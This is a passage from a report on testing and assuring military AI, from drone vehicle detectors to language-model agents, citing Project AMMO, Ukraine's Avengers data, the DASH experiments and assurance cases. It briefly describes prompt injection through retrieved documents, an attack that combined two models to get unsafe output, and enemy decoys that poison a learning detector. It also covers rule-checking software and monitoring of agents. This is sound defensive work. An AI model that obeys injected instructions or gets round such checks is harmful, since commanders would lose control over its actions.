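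The testers need the same comparison for images without vehicles, because a developer can increase detections by lowering the threshold. In the quiet sector, a model whose detection rate rises by 1.5 points finds 1.5 more vehicles per 10,000 images. If its false-alarm rate also rises by one point, analysts get 99 more false alarms.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

A test set becomes a little less independent each time its results influence the next version of the model. Training on the test set compromises it most quickly. Developers who learn that their detector missed 25 vehicles will want to train on those images, but if they do, later success on the same images may show only that the model has memorised them.

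Choosing between versions by their scores on the same test set gradually makes the best score less reliable. Suppose the developers submit 20 versions that all truly find 90 percent of vehicles, and the testers score each on the same 200 images. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best score would average about 94 percent by luck alone. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the developers would still tend to field the version with the most inflated score.

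Some evidence suggests that reusing a test set can do little damage. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images instead of overuse. This suggests that a reused test set can still show which of two versions is better. However, a drop of that size would refute a claim that a model scores 90 percent, whatever the cause. ImageNet's test set also has tens of thousands of images, and chance affects results much more in a test set of 200.

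Testers can keep a test set useful for longer by logging every use and telling developers only whether the model passed under each condition. They can also split the set, letting developers study the failures in one part and using the other only for release decisions. A command might replace a quarter of the set each season with images from new flights and give the retired images to the developers for training. When the images change, the testers should run the old version of the model on them too. Otherwise, if the score falls from 91 to 87 percent, nobody can tell whether the model got worse or the images got harder.

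### Frozen, scheduled or continuous

A command that freezes its model avoids having to retest it after software changes, but its test evidence can still become obsolete. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how this happened in 2022 to the Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team, which builds AI for analysing video. The team had trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces retreated from the north and stopped driving freely along roads, the unchanged models became much less useful.

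With scheduled updates, developers gather new data, retrain the model centrally and release a new version at set intervals, or sooner if the enemy changes something important. Each version stays the same long enough for testers to examine it. However, every release needs its own round of tests, and for some weeks crews use a model that everyone knows is out of date.

Continuous learning in the field would nearly eliminate that delay, since the model would adjust its own parameters after each sortie. But test results would then apply to a version no longer in use, and 50 drones that learned separately would become 50 different models. The models would also learn to flag less, because analysts would mostly supply corrections for false alarms. An enemy could teach a model to ignore tanks by repeatedly showing it decoys that analysts dismiss. If a command wanted such a system anyway, it could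 have each drone regularly test its current model and a frozen copy on the same stored, labelled images, and revert to the copy if the current model scored lower. This check would detect a decline only under the conditions shown in the stored images.

For the hypothetical detector, the best of these policies is to schedule updates, collect data continuously, and release an update early when there is a drift alarm or a new net that warrants it. The practical problem is how short the cycle can be while still leaving enough time for testing.

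### Project AMMO's six days

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. It began in 2022 as a joint effort with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. A model that has learned to pick out objects on sand may struggle on rock or among debris, and one DIU official told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. Updates had previously depended on the drones' maintenance schedule, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post from the project's main software supplier.

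DIU's project leader told Bloomberg that deploying a model had taken six months and now took less than a week. ExecutiveBiz, summarising a DIU announcement, reports that the tools cut update time by 97 percent in an exercise in autumn 2023. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* says deployment fell from six months to six days and retraining from 12 months to six days. Six days is about 3 percent of six months, so these figures agree, though they may well come from the same source. Another summary of the company's work, *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, gives two weeks for both deployment and retraining, which would still be much faster than before.

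In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. This is a supplier's forecast, and the Navy had not commented.

Much less is public about how the Navy checks a model before release. DIU's *Arize Ai*, a short product description, lists monitoring, retraining and compilation for particular hardware, and says the process lets the Pentagon validate and redeploy models quickly. Sailors review the images that the drones select. Stone reports that the Navy can monitor how models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. Domino quotes a commodore who said the Navy could update models quickly while remaining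 confident in their performance. None of these accounts gives a pass mark, a description of the test set, or detection rates before and after an update. The six-day figure is good evidence that the Navy can deliver a new model fast, but it doesn't measure how many mines the model finds.

A proper check could also be fast. It takes 59 independent passes without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that a model finds at least 95 percent of mines of a new type. A crew that laid dummy mines on the right kind of seabed and made ten passes a day would finish in six days, which is the length of the whole reported deployment. Much of the testing could overlap with other work if the dummies were ready in advance.

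### Ukraine's retraining

Ukraine has far more new data than the US Navy can get by photographing mines. The Avengers team keeps a validation dataset that does not overlap with its main collection. According to CSIS, a test for one Russian tank would include the tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. The team favours small models, each trained on one kind of footage, because they have proved much more accurate than a single large one. Ukrainian companies also find small models quick to retrain. Using separate models helps testers too, because retraining the model for one drone's camera cannot damage the model for another's.

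Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, provides the clearest figure for the pace of updates. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples for training and then upgrades its stations remotely, CSIS reports. Remote upgrades are a strong reason to release in stages, because they could spread a faulty model across the network.

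In 2026 Ukraine began to share its battlefield data with allies. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported the decision in March. By September up to a dozen British companies were to train models on the ministry's Avengers Labs platform, which holds more than 5 million labelled frames (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). In November Denmark signed a letter of intent that covers access to the same platform (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes a second platform, which focuses on images of enemy drones.

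The terms of access make independent testing harder. Livingstone notes that Ukraine releases the data after a delay, to protect soldiers, and that companies cannot download them. An official explains in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers instead submit their training and validation code to the platform. A British tester might therefore have to negotiate with Kyiv to inspect the labels or look for near-duplicates between training and test images. Partners also come to depend on the supply. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, observe that battlefield data lose value as a conflict changes, and that a partner who leaves loses the new data needed to keep models current.

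It is difficult to say whether this retraining has improved performance. In 2025 the ministry reported that Avengers could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video streams, a figure repeated in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. In 2026 Delo.ua's *Українські розробники отримали доступ до платформи Avengers Labs для навчання ШІ-дронів* again gave 70 percent, now for all enemy objects by day and night. Neither report includes a false-alarm rate or the test conditions. The unchanged figure could mean that retraining achieved little, or equally that the models kept up with an enemy who was hiding better, which would be a considerable success. The ministry could find out by running its 2025 and 2026 models on the same 2026 footage. If the old model found 50 percent and the new one 70, retraining would have added 20 percentage points.

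CSIS reports that drone strikes succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time with autonomous navigation, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it. The improvement comes from the drones' ability to finish an attack without a radio link, not from retraining.

### Approving changes in advance

Some of the delay between versions is administrative, and American medical-device law offers a way to reduce it. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. It may then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Any other significant change goes through the ordinary review.

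A plan for the hypothetical detector might let the developers add images of snow or new nets and adjust the threshold within a stated range. It would set the pass marks in advance, such as 90 percent detection in each condition and a drop of no more than five percentage points for any vehicle type. A new camera, a new kind of target or the removal of the analyst would require a new decision by the fielding authority.

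Approving updates in advance removes the wait for a signature, but testing takes as long as before. Advance approval also suits medicine better than war in one respect, because an enemy can study an AI system and adapt to it, unlike a tumour being scanned. A pre-approved plan for updating a military system should lapse when the enemy does something unforeseen, and an independent tester should be able to halt a release even if it technically follows the plan.

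### Thirty days, and the case for speed

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, ordered much faster deployment of commercial models. Its memorandum directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion in future purchases. It also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

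The aim concerns general-purpose models from AI companies, which raise their own testing problems, but the invented detector can show what fits into 30 days. Regression tests on stored images take a day. The 180-pass snow test, which a good detector seldom fails, takes 18 days at ten passes a day, or 36 if the weather allows flying only every other day. The 29-pass test would fit easily, but a good detector would usually fail it. Thirty days is therefore enough for a modest change if the test set and range are ready, but often too little for a change meant to cover a new condition. Access to the model before its public release would help more than a shorter test.

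The memorandum is right that delay does harm. Suppose a retrained detector has a 90 percent chance of working properly, in which case it finds 90 percent of vehicles, and a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that cuts its detection rate to 30 percent. A one-day regression test catches 80 percent of such faults, and a 30-day test catches all of them. Crews use the old version during testing and keep using it if the testers reject the new one. The table gives the average detection rate over the 60 days after retraining, assuming nobody notices the fault in use.

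| Policy (invented figures) | Old version now finds 60% | Old version now finds 88% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release at once | 84% | 84% |
| One-day test, then release | 86% | 88.6% |
| Thirty-day test, then release | 73.5% | 88.9% |

If new nets have made the old version much less reliable, a month of testing does more harm than the fault it guards against. If the old version still works nearly as well as before, the month-long test is slightly better than the one-day test, and immediate release is the worst choice. The one-day test is better than immediate release in both cases, which is a good reason not to treat all testing as an obstacle. These averages leave out rare but grave errors, such as newly flagging ambulances, which could justify a longer wait even when the old version is failing.

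A command can often release the new version quickly and still run the longer test. After the short test, it releases the version to a few drones, has analysts search all the images themselves, and widens its use as the remaining results come in.

### Setting the next expiry

The new expiry should be no later than when any necessary part of the evidence first stops applying. For the detector retrained in January and released on 1 February, the claim still ends on 31 March, because nobody has tested the new version in the spring. The claim's other triggers still apply.

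An expiry date alone gives weak protection against an enemy who adapts. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes innovation cycles of months, or sometimes weeks, at the Ukrainian front. If important changes arrived at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance that none had occurred would be 61 percent after 30 days and about 38 percent by 31 March. The fielding authority should therefore name someone who receives drift alarms and reports of new equipment, and who can declare the evidence expired the same day.

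The drones can keep flying after the claim expires. The authority can renew the claim after a short test on fresh images, narrow it to the conditions that still hold, or let crews use the detector only as a second check on their own search. If the command keeps the January version frozen through the summer, it can return that version to use in October, once testers have run it on new autumn images and looked at what the enemy has changed since.

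## Testing language models and agents whose training data are not disclosed

The command in the invented example can ask its developers for every image they used to train the detector, but a command that buys a commercial language model usually cannot get the training data. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which they seldom disclose, and then train it further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and carry out a task in several steps.

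American forces already rely on such systems. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System during the war in Iran, and Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that by May the Pentagon had cleared eight AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks, up from one.

In June, the Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents do not select or strike targets themselves, and promises rigorous testing. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence official from outside the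 programme who is enthusiastic about agents but says that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge.

### Why the data audit breaks down

Testers audit the detector's training data by listing the factors that matter, such as terrain and viewing angle, and counting the images for each combination. They cannot do this for a language model whose training data are undisclosed. Access to the data would help less than it does with images, because requests such as one for a battle plan cannot be described by a short list of factors.

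The buyer also can't tell whether the training data contained the test questions, a problem known as contamination, so a test score may overstate the model's accuracy on new questions by an unknown amount. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 test questions correctly. If none of them were in its training data, 84 percent is a fair estimate of its accuracy on similar new questions. If 40 were, and the model answered all of those from memory, it got 44 of the other 60 right, which suggests an accuracy of about 73 percent. If 60 were, the same calculation gives 60 percent.

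When military testers use public documents in place of classified ones, they may be testing a model on material from its training data. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes a test in which three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated three language models' answers to five questions about tactics. The researchers could not use classified documents, so they gave the system a published book chapter on fighting in pairs against a single opponent. On the first question, the models' average ratings were between 4 and 4.67 out of 5. But the models' training data may have included the chapter or discussions of it, so the ratings do not establish how well the system would answer from a classified manual that was not in that data.

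Commanders will mostly ask about classified or future situations, which public training data cannot contain. Questions about events after the model's training cannot have been in its data, so evaluators can use them for an uncontaminated test. However, the model's results on older questions are weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

### A gap in the rules

The Pentagon's main manual for operational testing of AI, as issued in December 2024, does not cover language models. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and many current language models fall under both exclusions. The manual focuses on models trained on labelled examples, for which test methods are most mature. The department promises to update it when methods for the other kinds mature.

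Later documents have started to address the gap. The Pentagon's AI guidebook, dated February 2025 in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, covers developmental testing. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) still treats the manual as the governing document in April 2026. It also describes a law that required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. A presidential memorandum signed that month made assurance one of its four pillars but, according to Kane and Chaudhry, did not name an office to do the work or direct any money to it. Until detailed procedures for generative AI are in force, a programme office that wants an operational test of an agent has to design much of the test itself.

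### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined how far existing test methods can fill this gap. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They then examined what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
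|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can represent many | The agent combines tools and steps in ways nobody listed |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult during the task |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | Users can add tools and further agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
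| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory changes behaviour under the same version number |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Parts behave in the assembled system as they did alone | Agents act on one another's unpredictable output |
| A human operator can understand the system and intervene in time | The agents may be too opaque, changeable and fast |

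An example from the paper shows why the first assumption matters. An agent proposes two reassignments of army units: one moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats "reassigns a unit" as one class of behaviour might check only the first and approve both.

The public record cannot support a broad claim about a whole agent system, so Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, and suggest methods for each.

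| Narrower claim | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The agent can be trusted in one stated role and context | Sample scenarios from the declared conditions of use |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable | Score the choice, order and content of each step |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they take effect | Try to make the agent break the written rules |
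| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeat runs from the same starting state |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was warranted | Replay a run with one item of memory altered |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the wrong information, in time | Trace the summaries and plans derived from it |
| Confidence in single agents still holds for the team | Rerun scenarios with the team organised differently |
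| Testers can observe and characterise messages between agents | Distort messages and measure the effect on the recipients |
| Testers can trace team failures to their origin and measure how errors spread | Insert known errors where one agent hands over to another |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that emerge only in the team | Monitor the team's behaviour over long periods |

None of these claims covers the eighth assumption, human supervision, which the researchers leave for later work. They ran no tests, but inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and descriptions of methods. Many of the methods they suggest are recent proposals that nobody has tried in military command. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

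The inference is still persuasive, and experiments support some of the assumptions. In one cited experiment, an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3 percent of the time, but succeeded 43 percent of the time by using them together. A command that tested each model separately would have badly underestimated the risk.

### A watch-keeping agent with a memory

Richard and colleagues call the fifth assumption evidence currency and illustrate it with an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships and aircraft for a naval task group. Officers change every few hours, but the agent's memory carries over, so each new officer inherits an up-to-date picture. The agent also passes on its own inferences without distinguishing them from observations.

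Suppose that on Monday the agent infers from a contact's slow speed that it is a fishing boat, and records this in its memory. On Wednesday it reads that record and does not ask an aircraft to look at the contact. The officer on watch cannot tell that nobody ever saw a fishing boat. An agent with an empty memory, as in the original test, might have asked for a closer look. No rule requires a new test, because the model, the software and the version number are the same. The command could freeze the memory to keep the test results valid, but it would lose the continuity between watches that it bought the agent for.

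One remedy in the paper is a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with the model, settings and starting memory that testers certified. The command periodically gives the twin a sample of the live inputs and compares its answers with those of the agent in use. A person has to judge the differences, because some are desirable and reflect true things that the agent in use has learned. Developers could also label every item in the agent's memory with its source and time so that an officer could separate sightings from guesses, but Richard and colleagues find that developers seldom do this.

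Testers can also set an expiry for reliability claims based on how long an agent has been building up memory. They could run the same scenarios on copies of the agent with no memory, a week's memory and a month's memory. Suppose the success rate is 90 percent after a week and 75 percent after a month. The claim should then lapse after a week unless testers have results for a period between the two. Once it lapses, the command could reset the memory or retest the agent with the memory it has built up.

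### Tests that remain possible

If testers can't check what went into a model, they have to rely more on how it handles scenarios it has not seen. Serving military staff are best placed to write these scenarios, since they know which details make a plan fail. They should write them after the model's training has ended, set the scoring rules before any test, and keep both from the supplier. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the contract has to forbid the supplier from storing the scenarios or training on them.

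Staff can also check for memorisation by altering a published problem so that its textbook answer no longer works, for example by moving the tanker aircraft out of reach. A model that still gives the textbook answer is probably recalling it. Serving staff tend to write scenarios about the wars they know, so some scenarios should come from a red team or from intelligence officers who study the enemy's newest methods.

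Each scenario needs several runs because a language model can give different answers to the same question, even with settings that users expect to remove the variation. An average of 90 percent could mean that the agent succeeds nine times in ten on every scenario, or that it always succeeds on nine scenarios in ten and always fails on the tenth. In the first case, taking a majority vote of three independent runs would raise the success rate to about 97 percent. In the second, voting would not help, and the command would need to find out what the failed scenarios have in common. One run of each scenario cannot show which case applies, but ten usually will. Repeated runs also show whether an apparent improvement is real. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported gains smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

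#### Scoring the steps

Testers should score the agent's steps as well as its final answer. Suppose the northern command adds an agent that works in ten steps, using the detector's flags, weather reports and intelligence to propose where to send the next drone. If each step is 98 percent reliable and errors are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require each step to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

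Errors at different steps of a task are rarely independent. In a ten-step task where each step is 98 percent reliable, 98 percent of runs are free of errors if errors occur only when a misread map reference spoils every step. If no run contains more than one error, only 80 percent are free of errors. The per-step figure alone therefore places the reliability of the whole task only between 80 and 98 percent.

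Correlation can also hide a group of very hard scenarios. Suppose steps are 99.5 percent reliable in nine scenarios out of ten and 84.5 percent reliable in the tenth, which involves snow. Average step reliability is 98 percent, and the agent completes about 87 percent of all tasks without error, but only 19 percent of those in snow. Correlation also weakens checks, because a second agent built on the same model may make the same mistake as the first and approve it.

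Agents can sometimes notice and repair their own errors. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes a ten-step task about 82 percent of the time. If it repairs half of its errors before the next step, each step becomes 99 percent reliable and the success rate rises to about 90 percent. But if its checking also spoils 1 percent of the correct steps, the success rate falls back to about 82 percent. Some steps also cannot be undone, such as sending an order that a unit has already carried out. Testers should therefore insert errors on purpose and count how many the agent repairs, how many it misses and how many it adds.

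Scoring every step takes a lot of staff time. Language models can do some of the scoring, but Richard and colleagues warn against relying on them for certification. In the first expert-labelled comparison of such automated judges, none did well on every type of task. When another study altered the agents' written reasoning but not their actions, judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 percent. It seems reasonable to let automated judges pick out suspicious runs for staff to examine, if staff also check a random sample of the others.

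#### Limits outside the model

Some safeguards do not depend on knowing the training data. As in run-time assurance, separate software that is simple enough to verify can check each action the agent tries to take with a tool, and block any that breaks a written rule. The invented command could let its agent read intelligence but not change it, and require an officer's approval before any drone moves. Such rules also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an enemy hides instructions in a document that the agent will retrieve.

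A rule that an agent may not reassign any unit within two hours of an attack would have protected the screening unit in the earlier example. However, someone has to think of such a rule in advance, and nobody can write "follow the commander's intent" as a rule that software can check.

### The DASH experiments

The best-known comparison of military plans made by people and by machines is a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software teams build tools for one kind of decision and military operators try them. An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that machine error was on par with human error in the first experiment, in April 2025.

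In the second test, AI tools and human staff proposed ways to match aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all the machine plans would have worked, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gave the example of a plan that might use an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The Department of War reported that the tools' accuracy was on par with human performance and that, in one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

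In the third experiment, in autumn 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to problems such as a damaged home base or a drifting Navy ship, as did tools from six companies and an Air Force team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the human plans. The operators took about 19 minutes, and the tools took less than one.

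The Air Force itself judged the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) names the raters, gives their criteria, says whether they knew which plans came from machines, or reports how many plans each percentage is based on. A copy of the solicitation on BidNet Direct lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as the intended measures, but does not define a viable plan.

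Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers put the operators under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems involving land, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real networks and data. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the developers of the best tool had reformatted all its spreadsheets and text for their software beforehand. Henley adds that people supplied weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them, which matters given the earlier trouble with clouds.

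The best tool probably did outperform these operators on these problems, given the large gap between 97 and 48 percent. The gap is weaker evidence about how the tool would compare with experienced staff doing familiar work, and the 97 percent is the score of the best tool, chosen after the scores were known. Even at that rate, if errors are independent, about a quarter of ten-plan sets would contain at least one plan that would fail, and an officer would have to find it. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. It is unclear how many of the tools used language models.

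A fairer comparison would put human and machine plans into the same format and have outside raters score them without knowing their origin. It would also give both sides the reformatted briefing and add a third group of experienced staff who use the tool. A later experiment in the series came somewhat closer to this design. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that veteran operators wrote the scenarios and that the Air Force Research Laboratory's software compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but gives no viability rates.

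### Whether broad pretraining makes up for missing military data

Supporters of general-purpose models can argue that a model trained on much of the world's writing needs few military examples, because it has already learned geography, physics, languages and much military history, and staff can supply the rest in a briefing. If the best tool in the third DASH experiment used such a model, the result offers some support, since a 20-page briefing was enough for the tool to handle problems that were new to it. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon.

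Sceptics reply that some important information is missing from public writing or wrong there. Ohlund warned that language models may not have learned military jargon and acronyms. The true range of a missile may be secret, an enemy's newest tactics may be only a week old, and an enemy can publish false information for models to learn. A model that lacks a fact may also make up a plausible one, in fluent prose that encourages automation bias. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text and so must fail on sufficiently complex tasks. This limit would apply even to a model trained on every military secret, but it is less of a problem for agents, which can work through more steps or run a separate program.

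Testers can check whether an agent relies on its briefing or its pretraining by running the same withheld scenarios with and without the briefing. If the scores are similar, the agent is relying mostly on its pretraining. Testers can then change a fact in the briefing so that it contradicts public sources. If the briefing puts a missile's range at 60 kilometres, public sources put it at 100, and the agent plans a launch from 80, it has used its pretraining instead of the briefing. A command that finds this error in even a few runs should have separate software check every range in a plan against the official figures.

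## Assembling the evidence and having it checked independently

In the invented example, the northern command now has a data audit, test scores, a simulator that failed its check, 20 live passes over snow and a plan for monitoring. Different people produced these for different purposes, and the assurance case has to show the fielding authority whether together they support the written claim about the detector.

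### A framework written for the Pentagon

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe how to build such a case in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Most of them worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They start every case from the same top claim, that the system will achieve what it is meant to within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. Developers then break this claim into smaller ones specific enough to test.

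The work has three phases. In the first, developers write down the claims, the kinds of evidence that would support them, and how reviewers will decide whether to accept the case. In the second, developers assess the system, fix the problems they find and assess it again, until reviewers have examined the case and someone with authority has accepted it. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, operators monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Because acceptance depends on this later monitoring, a case without a monitoring plan is incomplete.

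The framework is partly meant to save time. Kapusta and colleagues complain that separate offices for safety, cybersecurity, law and performance make developers rerun tests or write several slightly different reports, and that every office can miss the same problem. For example, a security team may look only for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither notices that a misleading pattern placed in front of the camera could make the robot swerve.

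Kapusta and colleagues do not specify what level of performance or risk is acceptable, or who does what. In their framework, developers set the criteria that everyone else uses to express confidence, and a system counts as assured once the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and accept the case for it. Because people can be confident for bad reasons, the framework leads to justified confidence only if someone competent is in a position to reject the case.

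Britain's Ministry of Defence assigns responsibility more clearly. Under JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, the main defence organisations each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the policy. Naming an officer is useful because someone has to explain why a weak case was accepted, but the officer still needs people who can test the system.

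### The case for the invented detector

The command's written claim already makes the general claim specific. It sets limits of at least 90 percent detection and at most 5 percent false alarms, which apply separately to bare ground and snow. The testers further divide bare ground into fields and forest because they had listed terrain as a factor before the tests began.

| Part of the claim (invented figures) | Evidence | Finding |
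|---|---|---|
| Bare fields, detection | Found 342 of 360 vehicles (95%) | Supported |
| Bare fields, false alarms | Flagged 30 of 1,000 empty images (3%) | Supported |
| Bare forest, detection | Found 34 of 40 vehicles (85%) | Unresolved |
| Bare forest, false alarms | Flagged 70 of 1,000 empty images (7%) | Fails |
| Snow, detection | Found the vehicle on 15 of 20 live passes (75%) | Fails |
| Snow, false alarms | None | No evidence |

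The snow result counts against the detector, because one that just met the 90 percent limit would miss five or more vehicles in 20 passes only about 4 percent of the time. The simulator's prediction of 95 percent cannot support the claim, because the same live passes refuted that prediction.

In the bare-ground result, the pooled detection rate of 94 percent would have passed easily. But too few of the images show forest, and reweighting to correct for this gives a rate of 90 percent, give or take about 6 points, so the testers can't show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit. The argument that the test conditions matched those of use would have been wrong, even though the images and scoring were sound.

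A full case has further branches, which must show that the detector raises few enough flags for the analysts to check, that the drone carries the same version the testers examined, and that someone is watching for drift. Each branch adds some doubt to the top claim. If that claim needs four parts to be true, and an assessor believes each with 95 percent probability, the probability that the claim is true could be as low as 80 percent. It reaches 95 percent only if anything that would make one part false would make the others false too.

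### Looking for reasons the claim might be false

Genuine evidence can still fail to support a claim. A possible reason for such a failure is called a defeater, and a good case lists each defeater and what the testers did about it. For the claim about bare fields, the list might begin as follows.

| Doubt (invented example) | Check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Images from one flight may be too alike to count separately | Read the flight logs | The 360 images came from 120 flights, three from each. With a within-flight correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 225 independent images, which is still enough |
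| The detector may respond to tracks instead of vehicles | Erase the vehicles from 200 images | It flagged 7 of them, about the rate for empty fields |
| Annotators may have overlooked the vehicles that are hardest to see | Compare the labels with position records for 60 vehicles | They had marked all 60, so they probably overlook fewer than 5 percent |
| The enemy may have a new net | Study recent photographs from the front | No new net so far, but someone has to keep looking |

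The third answer is weaker than it looks. If annotators overlooked 5 percent of vehicles and the detector missed all of those too, its true detection rate would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. That would use up the whole margin, leaving none for sampling error. Reviewers should therefore consider the remaining doubts together, since several that seem harmless separately may combine to invalidate the claim.

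### Narrowing the claim, testing more or refusing

The authority cannot accept the claim as written. It could restrict the claim to bare fields, where the evidence is good, but that would cover only about 40 percent of the region's vehicles, because a fifth are in snow and half of the rest are in forest. Analysts would have to search the other images without relying on the detector. People could at least tell where the claim applies, since a map shows where the forest is and a crew can see snow.

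Limiting the claim to the part that passed also resembles choosing a flattering measure after seeing the scores. Luck is an unlikely explanation here, because even after allowing for similar images, a detector with a true rate of 90 percent would do this well over fields less than 1 percent of the time. An independent reviewer should still ask for new images of fields before signing.

More trials would help with some of the gaps. The detection rate in forest could be anywhere from about 70 to 94 percent, and another 180 passes would probably settle whether it meets the limit, although the false alarms there would remain a problem. More flights in snow would mostly give a more exact measure of the failure. If the detector's true detection rate there is 75 percent, it would get through the 29-pass test about once in 4,000 attempts. Its developers need to retrain it, and the testers then have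 to collect the snow evidence again for the new version.

Refusal makes sense if the narrower claim is not worth the cost of the system, or if the authority expects crews to use the flags everywhere anyway. A milder option is for analysts to search every image themselves and then use the detector as a second check. This might find some vehicles they missed, but it saves them no time, and saving time may have been the reason for buying the detector.

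### Cases that argue for a decision already made

Critics often say that assurance cases become paperwork to support what an organisation has already decided to do. A British military example is the safety case that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, completed in 2005 for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. Its producers had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, did not check the work properly.

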